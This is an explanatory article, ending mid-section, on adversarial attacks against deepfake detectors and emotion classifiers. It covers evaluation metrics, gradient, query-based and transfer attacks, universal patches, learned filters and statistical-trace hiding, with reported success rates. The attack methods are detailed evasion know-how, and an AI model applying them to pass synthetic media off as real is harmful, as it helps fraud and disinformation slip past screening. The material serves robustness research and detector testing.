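# Adversarial robustness of deepfake detectors and emotion classifiers, and how it differs between categories

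## What do these classifiers decide, and what counts as an attack on them?

A deepfake detector is a program that labels an image, video or voice recording as real or synthetic. An emotion classifier takes the same kinds of input, or a piece of text or music, and assigns the emotion it expresses. Training adjusts each program's parameters, a large set of internal numbers, until its outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. An attacker can often make either program give a wrong answer by changing the input so slightly that a person doesn't notice.

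The word "deepfake" at first meant a manipulated face. *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways of making one: synthesising a whole face, altering an attribute, swapping identities and swapping expressions. Generators can now produce any scene, so newer detectors have to handle images of any subject. Research on fooling classifiers is older than deepfakes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to work from 1988, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2004, and dates an effective method against neural networks to 2013.

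### From a score to a label

A detector's last layer produces a number, usually a logit $z$, which the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into a probability that the item is fake. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 1.5 means 82%. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector labels every item that scores at or above it "fake". A probability of 0.5 is the common default, but the operator can choose a different one.

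A detector makes a miss when it accepts a synthetic item as real, and a false alarm when it labels a real item synthetic. These terms are clearer than "false positive", which can mean either error depending on whether researchers score how fake or how genuine an item is.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, show how lopsided the two errors can get. They took a speech detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech, and set its threshold so that both error rates on that collection were 0.21%. Then they kept the threshold and ran the detector on In-the-Wild, a different collection of 31,779 recordings. The rates they report work out to roughly these counts:

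| In-the-Wild recordings | Labelled synthetic | Accepted as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 15,710 (false alarms) | 4,250 | 19,963 |
| Synthetic | 11,780 | 35 (misses) | 11,816 |

This kind of table, with the true class in the rows and the classifier's answer in the columns, is called a confusion matrix. The detector missed almost no fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. Its overall accuracy of about 50% doesn't show that nearly all the errors were on genuine speech.

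Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. The equal error rate, or EER, is the value at which the two are equal. On In-the-Wild it is 11.2%, which would mean about 2,230 false alarms and 1,320 misses. The EER can make a detector seem more usable than it is, because finding this threshold requires the correct labels of the test recordings, which nobody screening incoming calls has. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio detectors, makes the same objection to the EER and reports accuracy at a single threshold for all test sets.

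The other common summary is the AUC, the probability that a random fake scores as more fake than a random real item. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. The AUC needs no threshold, which is convenient but limits what it measures. Zhou and Wang prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the EER unchanged, because it preserves the order of the items. The AUC stays the same for the same reason. A detector's scores can therefore all move to the wrong side of its threshold without changing either measure, as long as their order is preserved.

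Deng and colleagues still prefer threshold-free measures, arguing that real media vastly outnumber fakes in circulation and that thresholds tend to be biased under such imbalance. This is reasonable for comparing detectors in the laboratory, but an attacker faces a system whose threshold is already set, often strictly. At a threshold that mislabels 1% of real items, the image detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) caught 58% of the fakes and the video detector only 24%, a weakness that a high AUC can hide.

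Counting items instead of rates can also mislead. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a competition team's threshold rule that caught 825 more fakes out of 5,000 but added 392 false alarms among 2,000 real images. That is a net gain of 433 correct labels, but the detection rate rose by 16.5 percentage points while the false alarm rate rose by 19.6, a net loss if both classes count equally. In the official evaluation, the system labeled only 43–57% of the real images correctly.

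### Emotions as labels and as positions on a scale

An emotion classifier usually has more than two answers to choose from. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, built a typical one for speech. They cut recordings into three-second pieces and converted each piece into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of 128 frequency bands by 261 time steps that holds the loudness of each band at each moment. A neural network turns the grid into five logits, one per emotion, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to 1:

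$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier picks the emotion with the highest probability, so an attacker has to raise another emotion's score above it rather than cross a fixed threshold. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for fear, 1.5 for surprise and 0 for the other three emotions. The label is then fear, with a probability of 50% against 30% for surprise. An attacker has to close a gap of 0.5 to get "surprise", but a gap of 2.0 to get "happiness". The confusion matrix now has a row and a column for every emotion, and the row for fear shows how often fear is misread as each of the others.

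Facchinetti and colleagues removed anger and one or two other emotions from each of their three datasets (German, Italian and English), partly because some classes overlapped and partly to balance the numbers. A classifier with no "anger" label cannot label any recording as angry, and a class that looks robust among five labels might not be robust among eight.

The correct answer is also less clear for an emotion classifier than for a deepfake detector, where an image either came from a camera or did not. Human annotators label the emotion a face displays, which *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from what the person feels. Annotators disagree on ambiguous faces. Fearful and surprised faces look similar, and most public datasets contain far more neutral and happy faces than any others. Classifiers therefore make some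 errors on rare emotions even without an attack.

Other systems predict two continuous values, valence and arousal, instead of labels. *CETalk* (2026), a system for animating talking heads, defines valence as how positive or negative an emotion is and arousal as how activated the person is. Emotion labels correspond to typical regions of the valence–arousal plane (*FIELDS*, 2025), but they don't indicate intensity.

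With no label to get wrong, error becomes a distance. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, scores such predictions by their mean squared error and by the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$CCC = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(p,g)}{\mathrm{var}(p)+\mathrm{var}(g)+(\bar{p}-\bar{g})^2}$$

$p$ stands for the predictions, $g$ for the true values, and the bars mark their means. The variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance, cov, is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The last term in the denominator is useful for studying attacks because it captures shifts that correlation misses. If an attack raised every arousal prediction of an otherwise perfect predictor by one standard deviation, the correlation would stay at 1, but the CCC would drop to 2/3. To report an "attack success rate" for such a system, researchers must also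 decide how large a shift counts as success.

### Three kinds of category

"This detector is weaker on some categories than on others" can mean three different things.

The category may be an output class, meaning a label the classifier can give, such as real or fake for a deepfake detector and fear or joy for an emotion classifier. It may also be the source, meaning the generator or technique that made a fake, or the content, such as the person in the picture or the emotion on the face.

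*REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing image detectors, shows that performance can differ by the source of the generated images. The real images stay the same for each detector, so a change in its AUC can only come from the generated ones. The average AUC is 0.867 on the validation images and 0.859 on the test images, but 0.754 and 0.744 on a further set from open-source and proprietary generators. Performance can also differ by content: Deng and colleagues review several studies that found unequal performance across genders and other groups, including one in which a well-known detector did worse on women.

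The three kinds of category divide errors differently. Everything from a given generator is fake, so a breakdown by source can only divide the misses (fakes labeled real). A breakdown by content divides both misses and false alarms (real videos labeled fake), since frightened faces occur in both real and fake videos. The same word can also refer to different kinds of category depending on the classifier. "Fear" is an output class for an emotion classifier, but for a deepfake detector it is content that the detector does not have to classify.

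### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very little, so that a classifier gets it wrong while a human still sees or hears the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) limits the alteration by defining, for each input, the set of changes the attacker may make. The most common choice lets every pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by about 3% of the full range.

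Perturbation budgets are comparable only when they apply to the same input representation. A change of 0.01 in a spectrogram cell is not equivalent to a change of 0.01 in a sound wave. Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, so an attacker must replace whole characters or words while keeping the meaning intact.

How does the attacker find the right change within the budget? Training a classifier relies on a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when the classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives input $x$ a wrong answer and $y$ is the right one. Training changes $\theta$ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes $x$ to make the loss large. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in one step:

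$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by the whole budget.

A detector simple enough to work out by hand makes the effect visible. Let it multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and add up the results to get the logit for "fake". The weights have an average size of 0.05, some positive and some negative. The attacker has a fake image with a logit of 1.5 and a budget of 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by one step and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. All 10,000 changes push the logit the same way, by a total of

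$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 1.96$$

The logit falls from 1.5 to −0.46, which lowers the probability of "fake" from 82% to 39%. With the threshold at 50%, the detector now classifies the image as real.

Random noise of the same size would barely move the logit. About half of the changes would push it up and half down, and with weights all of size 0.05 the typical net movement would be 0.02, a hundred times less than under the attack. This is why a detector can work on visibly grainy images and still fail on a change that nobody can see. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, the attack moves the score by the budget times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. The movement therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. They tested the attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten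 3s from 7s, for which FGSM is exactly the worst possible change. With a large budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found evidence against it: a normal input and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The sum above explains how many tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

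If the loss surface bends, one big step is a crude way to climb it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right)$$

Each round recomputes the gradient at the current point and takes a step of size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel outside the allowed set $S$ back to its limit. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from two datasets of small images, but PGD has become a standard test. Their defence, adversarial training, trains the model on the examples PGD produces.

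Robust accuracy is the share of items that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked items that end up misclassified, and it depends heavily on whether the count includes items the classifier already got wrong before the attack. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the robust accuracy of three image detectors to nearly 0%, on fakes from four generators. The test sets held equal numbers of real and synthetic images. An attack on the fakes alone could hardly push accuracy below 50%, so either the attack also flipped real images or the count left them out. Separate figures for real and synthetic images would show which was the case.

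### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. Attacks that use the parameters are called white-box attacks. Few real attackers have that much access, but these attacks are still worth studying because, as NIST notes, they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Grey-box attackers know only part of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

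A black-box attacker may only be able to submit items and see the system's outputs. If the system returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and seeing how the score changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that is already misclassified and use further queries to search along the decision boundary. According to NIST, recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so the number needed is a practical obstacle only where someone limits or monitors queries.

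A transfer attack can work without querying the target. The attacker computes the change on a substitute model and uses it against the real target, hoping that both make similar mistakes, which they often do. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studies detectors that pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and judge the image by how accurately it is rebuilt. The attacker does not know which of three autoencoders the detector uses, but changes computed on any one of them worked against detectors built on all three.

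Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as labeling anger as joy. All seven attacks that Facchinetti and colleagues ran on speech were untargeted, so their success shows that an attacker can change the label, but not that the attacker can choose the new one. This distinction disappears when there are only two labels, and attacks differ instead in whether they make a fake pass as real or a real recording look fake.

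### Attack or ordinary damage?

Social networks compress and resize nearly all uploads, and this alone can make a detector less accurate. Deng and colleagues list compression, blur and resizing as tests of robustness and discuss adversarial attacks separately. An attacker searches for the detector's weak direction, whereas compression is applied without regard to it. In the linear example, compression would therefore behave more like the random noise than like the attack, unless the detector relied on the fine detail that compression removes.

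In practice the distinction is unclear. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

*WildFakeToolBench* (2026) tests detectors against this sort of folk knowledge. An automated system collected image-processing tricks from forums, software repositories and photography tutorials and turned them into code, without any feedback from a detector. Each of the six detectors failed against at least one of the resulting tools. These count as deliberate attacks because the purpose is evasion and the tester can try several settings. The attacks use no gradients, and the processed image must keep a structural similarity of at least 0.75 to the original, where 1 means identical. That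 limit allows changes far larger than 8/255 in individual pixels, so the failures are not comparable with the PGD results, even for detectors of the same type.

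## How are image and video deepfake detectors evaded?

*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) set the pattern for later work on getting detectors to classify fakes as real. Its main target was an image detector that Wang and colleagues had trained on 720,000 images, half real and half from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. The detector was robust by the usual tests, as it caught fakes from ten other generators and its AUC stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring.

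### Four ways past one detector

Let $f(x)$ be the detector's score for image $x$, with higher values meaning "more likely fake", and let $\tau$ be its threshold. The attacker wants the smallest change $\delta$ that brings a fake below the threshold:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta)<\tau$$

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and maximise the error. This attack fixes the error and minimises the size. Gradient descent can't handle the hard constraint, so Carlini and Farid moved it into the quantity to minimise:

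$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 + c\,f(x+\delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets the size of the penalty for looking fake to the detector. If it is too low, the change is tiny but the detector still catches the image, and if it is too high, the change is larger than necessary. Binary search found a suitable value, with 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each value tried.

The resulting changes were so small that saving the image as an ordinary PNG file rounded them away. A revised attack therefore changed each pixel by at most 1/255, which flips its lowest bit, and repeatedly restored the pixels that had changed least. Flipping the lowest bit of 1% of the pixels got half of the fakes past the detector, and flipping 4% got 89.7% past. Fooling an object classifier with the same architecture equally often required a distortion more than 16 times larger.

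Getting a fake past a detector's threshold is easier than lowering the detector's AUC to near zero. Carlini and Farid set the threshold at a 5% false alarm rate, so a fake passes once it scores below the top 5% of real images. An AUC near zero means that fakes score below almost all real images. To lower the AUC, they fixed a limit on the changes to each fake and reduced its score as much as possible within that limit. Changing 40% of the pixels lowered the AUC to 0.27, and allowing changes to all of them lowered it to 0.0005.

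| Attack | What the attacker changes | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-bit flips | any pixel, by at most 1/255 | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Universal patch | a visible square covering 1% of the image | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| Latent-space change | one of the generator's inputs | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Transfer | any pixel, by at most 1/255, computed on another detector | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Carlini and Farid computed a 24-by-24-pixel patch of noise that lets almost any fake evade the detector. They did this by minimising the detector's score over 5,000 fakes instead of one. An attacker then only has to paste the patch into a corner of the image.

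The latent-space attack changes an input to the image generator. StyleGAN, which generates faces, takes one input $z$ for features such as pose and gender and another, $w$, for details such as freckles. Carlini and Farid searched for a single value of $w$ that lowered the detector's score whatever the value of $z$. The resulting faces were as photorealistic as before. A perturbation budget has little meaning here, because the attacker generates a new image instead of altering an old one.

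The transfer attack used a substitute detector trained for the purpose, a smaller network with an AUC of only 0.85. Changes computed on this substitute still lowered the target detector's AUC to 0.22, well below chance. The operator can't fix this by reversing the labels, because unaltered fakes would then pass as real.

Carlini and Farid suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector was so sensitive because it had learned to rely on a compression artefact in its training images. When they averaged the changes needed to fool it over 2,000 images, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. A second detector, which Frank and colleagues had based on the frequency artefacts of GANs, went from catching 99% of ProGAN images to catching none when an attack changed the lowest bit of half the pixels. Carlini and Farid also got real images classified as fake,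 though that took larger changes.

A real adversary probably wouldn't go to the trouble of optimising an attack. Someone who needs a profile picture can upload different fakes until one passes, which takes ten attempts on average against a detector that catches 90%. Optimised attacks matter more when the attacker needs one particular image to pass. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) found that newer detectors are also highly vulnerable, and they fooled a commercial tool as well.

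### What video adds

A common type of video detector around 2020 found the face in each frame, cropped and resized it, and passed the crop to an image classifier. An attacker therefore had to fool the classifier hundreds of times per video, with changes that survived video compression. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) showed how to do both in *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*, an extended version of their paper *Adversarial Deepfakes*.

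Their basic attack alters the face crop, puts it back into the frame and moves on to the next frame. For each crop $x'$ it minimises

$$\max\left(Z_{fake}(x')-Z_{real}(x'),\,0\right)$$

where $Z$ is the logit for each label. The loss reaches zero as soon as "real" wins, and the attack stops there. This keeps the change small, about 1/255 per pixel on average against the XceptionNet detector, but leaves no safety margin. XceptionNet accepted 99.9% of the attacked frames as real when Hussain and colleagues saved them uncompressed, and only 58% after JPEG compression.

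To build in a margin, they minimised the average loss over random distortions $t$ of the crop:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\max\left(Z_{fake}(t(x'))-Z_{real}(t(x')),\,0\right)\right]$$

This method is called expectation over transformation. At every step, the attack tries twelve distorted copies: three blurred, three with added noise, three shifted sideways, and three shrunk and then enlarged. The average change tripled, and 98% of the frames now passed after JPEG compression, although JPEG was not among the distortions the attack had tried. Even at a very high level of H.264 compression, the format of most online video, 80% of the frames passed.

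Hussain and colleagues also attacked without access to the model's parameters, using only the probabilities it returned. They added random noise $\delta_i$ to the frame $n$ times, scaled by $\sigma$, and recorded the resulting probability of "real", $F$:

$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,F(x+\sigma\delta_i)$$

Noise that raised the probability gets a large weight in the sum, so the sum points roughly in the direction that increases the probability. The basic version of the attack took 985 queries per frame, and the compression-resistant version took 2,153. The test videos had about 425 frames each, so attacking one video took roughly 420,000 or 915,000 queries. A limit on queries therefore hinders attacks on video much more than attacks on single images.

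Their fakes came from four techniques in FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated face videos. Two of the techniques, FaceSwap and Deepfakes (here the name of a specific program), replace the face, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change its expression. The table shows how often XceptionNet accepted frames from each as real after JPEG compression:

| Technique | Basic attack | Compression-resistant | Queries only | Queries, compression-resistant |
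|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 43% | 99% | 56% | 79% |
| Face2Face | 53% | 99% | 81% | 94% |
| FaceSwap | 43% | 95% | 24% | 63% |
| NeuralTextures | 95% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

NeuralTextures fakes were the most vulnerable to attack. They were also the hardest to detect without an attack, with an accuracy of 92% against about 97% for the others, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap of more than 40 points under the basic attack. The query attack needed to change them only about half as much as the other fakes, as one would expect if they start out closer to the decision boundary. The order changed with the detector, though. On a second detector, MesoNet, the Deepfakes videos were the easiest to pass off as real using queries. FaceSwap was the most resistant, or tied for most resistant, in nearly every test on both detectors.

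The random distortions also helped changes computed on one detector fool others. Detectors use different face finders and so crop the same face slightly differently, and the shifts and resizing imitate these differences. Hussain and colleagues tested this on four detectors from the top three teams in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. Changes computed with the basic attack on one team's XceptionNet fooled the other three detectors only 12–13% of the time, while the compression-resistant version fooled them 34–49% of the time. When computed on the most robust of the four detectors, the compression-resistant changes fooled the others at least 72% of the time. These rates count both fakes classified as real and real videos classified as fake, including errors the detectors would have made without the attack, so they don't measure how many additional fakes got through.

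Hussain and colleagues attacked a detector that analyses seven frames at a time, which means the attacker has to keep the motion consistent as well. Fooling it required a larger change than fooling a single-frame detector. With full access to the detector, they still succeeded on every uncompressed sequence, and the compression-resistant version of the attack succeeded on every compressed one. The query attack was less successful. It fooled the detector on 88% of uncompressed sequences, but only 24% after compression, or 51% with the compression-resistant version.

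Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, found a weakness specific to such detectors. They treated the brightness of each patch of the face over 16 frames as a signal and split it into frequencies. Each frequency has an amplitude $A$, which measures its strength, and a phase $P$, which carries the timing of movements such as blinks. They then removed the amplitude in a narrow band with a mask $M$, kept the phase, and rebuilt the signal:

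$$\tilde{x}(t)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(A(\omega)\,M(\omega)\,e^{jP(\omega)}\right)$$

The filter uses no gradient from the detector. In the worst cases, it cut the AUC by 41% for detectors that carry a memory from frame to frame, by 37% for convolutional ones and by 31% for transformers, which compare all frames with each other. Gu and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely on shortcuts in the amplitudes instead of following the facial movement. The AUC could have fallen because fakes looked more real to the detectors or because real videos looked more fake, and only the former would help someone evade detection.

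### One change for many fakes

Computing a new change for every frame takes time and skill. Hussain and colleagues therefore trained fixed patterns on 100 videos, each of which could be added unchanged to every frame of other videos. Each pattern fooled its target detector every time, and the best one also worked at least 75% of the time on the other three detectors. An attacker can share such a pattern with people who know nothing about machine learning. However, the patterns are more visible than the frame-by-frame attacks, because they could change a pixel by up to 40/255 rather than 16/255.

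Galdi, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *2D-Malafide*, replaced the added pattern with a filter. A filter sets each pixel to a weighted sum of its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere in the image. Ordinary blurring works this way. For each deepfake technique $a$, they chose the weights $m^{(a)}$ to maximise the detector's "genuine" score $s$ over many fakes $p_i^{(a)}$ made with that technique:

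$$\max_{m^{(a)}}\sum_i s\left(p_i^{(a)} * m^{(a)}\right)$$

The asterisk stands for applying the filter. A 3-by-3 filter has only nine weights to learn. The attacker trains a separate filter for each technique, so each filter can target the traces that its technique leaves. The next table gives the equal error rates of two detectors, CADDM and SBI, with 27-by-27 filters. The last column shows the results when Galdi and colleagues used the filters trained on CADDM against SBI.

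| Technique | CADDM, no attack | CADDM, own filter | SBI, no attack | SBI, own filter | SBI, CADDM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 0.0% | 46.4% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Face2Face | 1.3% | 49.8% | 1.4% | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| FaceShifter | 1.3% | 50.2% | 7.1% | 43.3% | 7.2% |
| FaceSwap | 0.7% | 46.4% | 1.4% | 39.4% | 7.7% |
| NeuralTextures | 2.5% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 45.2% | 6.0% |

Filters trained against CADDM reduced it to near chance on all five techniques. SBI seems to resist the attack on Deepfakes, where its error is 6.9%, compared with about 40% on the other techniques, but this is probably an artifact of how the filter was trained. A smaller 9-by-9 filter raised the error on Deepfakes to 13.9%. The 27-by-27 filter can copy any smaller one by setting its outer weights to zero, so a good search should have raised the error at least as much. Researchers should check that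 the attack on a category converged before calling that category robust.

The filters hardly transferred between detectors. No filter trained on one detector pushed the other's equal error rate above about 10%, and some made the fakes easier to detect. An 81-by-81 filter trained on CADDM lowered SBI's equal error rate on FaceShifter from 7.1% to 2.2%. The large filters also distort faces badly, sometimes beyond recognition, so the filtered images might get past an unattended system but not a person who looks at them.

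### Hiding the statistical traces

The attacks described so far use gradients. Another approach targets the traces that reveal a fake. Some GANs rarely produce very bright or very dark pixels. Many leave too much energy in the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and regular peaks in the frequency spectrum. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) describes such frequency cues as easy to disturb.

Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*, used one kind of ordinary image damage against each trace. Changing the exposure of parts of the image supplies the missing bright and dark pixels, blur removes the excess fine detail, and noise covers the regular peaks. Their attack, StatAttack, applies all three in turn and adjusts them together, down to a separate blur width for every pixel:

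$$\min_\theta\; \mathrm{MMD}\left(P_\theta(\text{fakes}),\,\text{real images}\right)+S \quad\text{such that}\quad \|N\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

$P_\theta$ is the combined damage, $S$ keeps the exposure changes smooth and $N$ is the noise. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two sets of images, here using the features that a detector extracts from them. PGD pushes each fake across one detector's boundary at the nearest point, whereas StatAttack moves the fakes as a group towards the real images, so other detectors should also classify them as real if they have learned similar statistics.

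The results partly support this. On ProGAN faces, changes computed on a ResNet detector with PGD fooled an EfficientNet detector 13% of the time, and StatAttack raised this to 73%. On StyleGAN2 faces, the increase was smaller, from 24% to 43%. Detectors that analyse the frequency spectrum were harder to fool. PGD changes computed on ResNet fooled them at most 8% of the time, and StatAttack fooled them 11–26% of the time, depending on the generator and the detector. When Hou and colleagues tested each kind of damage alone, noise fooled the two frequency detectors least often (3–5%) and exposure most often (11–14%).

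The comparison is biased towards StatAttack, however, because Hou and colleagues limited PGD to 8/255 per pixel but limited only the noise in their own attack. Its exposure and blur changes can alter a pixel by much more. An automatic quality measure gave the two attacks similar scores, which is some reassurance, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of matching statistics from that of making larger changes.

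### Fooling a detector the attacker has never seen

Operators often keep their detectors private, which makes transfer attacks the most realistic of the optimised attacks. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a study of adversarial training, therefore focuses on them. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of attacked images that anyone can use to test whether a new detector is vulnerable to transfer attacks.

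They started from 4,800 real images and 19,200 fakes from four text-to-image generators, three versions of Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF. Then they looked for changes that raise the average loss of $M=7$ detectors at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}L(\theta_m,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

A change that fools all seven detectors is more likely to exploit a weakness they share than a quirk of one. Eddoubi and colleagues ran only ten steps of PGD, because a longer search tends to fit these detectors too closely and transfer less well. They repeated this with two other attack methods and with budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, which produced 216,000 attacked images.

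Three of the seven detectors extract features with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Three are convolutional networks that process the whole image. The last, by Cavia and colleagues, evaluates patches of 9 by 9 pixels separately and combines the results. Four of the seven had to be retrained first, since some published versions did no better than chance on these images even without an attack.

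With full access to a detector and a budget of 16/255, the attack reduced every AUC to 0.05 or less. To test transfer, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each detector with changes computed on one other detector, and then with changes computed on the other six together:

| Detector | AUC, no attack | Worst single substitute | Best single substitute | Other six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (convolutional) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
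| Corvi (convolutional) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Chen (convolutional) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Cavia (patches) | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Ojha (CLIP) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Koutlis (CLIP) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Chen (CLIP) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

For six of the seven targets, the best single substitute did more damage than all six combined. But the wrong substitute had almost no effect on some targets, and combining all six means the attacker doesn't have to guess which one to use.

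These AUCs seem lower than an evader would achieve in practice, because Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real images too, pushing them towards "fake" while pushing the fakes towards "real". An evader can alter only the fakes. They also define "attack success rate" as the relative drop in AUC, so a rate of 98% doesn't mean that 98% of the fakes passed as real. They don't call the changes invisible, and at 16/255 the average structural similarity to the original was 0.63, below the minimum of 0.75 that *WildFakeToolBench* required. The drop in AUC does come from the optimisation, though, since random noise within the same limits lowered the AUC by at most 16%, compared with 65–87% for the attack.

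Nine further detectors, which weren't used to make the images, performed worse on them to varying degrees. At 16/255, the AUC of one called DDA fell from 0.93 to 0.34 and that of OmniAID from 0.78 to 0.15. The other seven lost between 13% and 28% of their AUC. In a small trial of two commercial services on 50 fakes, one service's detection rate fell from 66% to 0% and the other's from 60% to 44%. Eddoubi and colleagues treat failure on the collection as showing that a detector isn't robust, but a detector that passes might still be fooled by an attack designed for it.

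Robustness rankings can be misleading, as results for the patch-based design show. In RAID, it was the most resistant to the combined attack, while the CLIP detectors were among the weakest. Levy and Liebmann (2024) found the reverse in *Nearly Solved?*, using a genetic algorithm that needs only the detector's scores. The algorithm tries several random changes, keeps the most successful, combines them and mutates the results. It made the patch-based detector miss about 70% of the fakes it had previously caught, compared with only about 30% for a CLIP-based detector. Levy and Liebmann attribute the difference to CLIP's use of meaning instead of local texture.

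A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that the patch-based detector may have resisted RAID's attack because the attack used no good substitute for it. RAID computed the changes used against each CLIP detector partly on two other CLIP detectors, but none of the other six detectors closely resembled the patch-based one. The genetic algorithm needs no substitute because it queries its target directly. Levy and Liebmann's evidence is also weak, since their CLIP detector had an AUC of only 0.64 before any attack.

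Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested how similarity between detectors affects transfer. They trained 60 detectors by combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. They then attacked 2,000 fakes on each detector with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested the altered fakes on all the others. Their rates are easier to interpret than RAID's because they altered only fakes and counted only those the target detector had caught before the attack.

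Attacks developed on an average substitute detector transferred poorly to the target. AutoAttack, a combination of standard methods, succeeded 7% of the time, and an attack that uses expectation over transformation succeeded 20% of the time. AutoAttack's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when the substitute had the target's exact architecture. The other attack gained most when the substitute shared the target's pretraining (21 points) or training fakes (19 points). An attacker who knows what a private detector was trained on may therefore gain about as much as one who knows its architecture.

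Mamede and colleagues also calculated how many fakes would pass if the attacker could use the best substitute for each image. The figure was 64%, even after excluding substitutes that shared the target's architecture or were trained on all the same fakes. This is an upper limit, because the attacker has to find out which version works. Under their rules there are 60 to 80 candidates per image, so someone who can submit that many and see the resulting labels could reach 64%, but someone with a single attempt would do much worse.

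### Making a fake hard to rebuild

Some detectors have no trained classifier to attack. Latent diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion and Flux, first generate a compressed representation and then turn it into an image with the decoder $D$ of an autoencoder. An image made this way is something the decoder can produce. If the encoder $E$ compresses it again and the decoder rebuilds it, little changes. A photograph contains detail that the decoder can't reproduce as well. The detector AEROBLADE uses this difference directly:

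$$\Delta(x)=d\left(x,\,D(E(x))\right)$$

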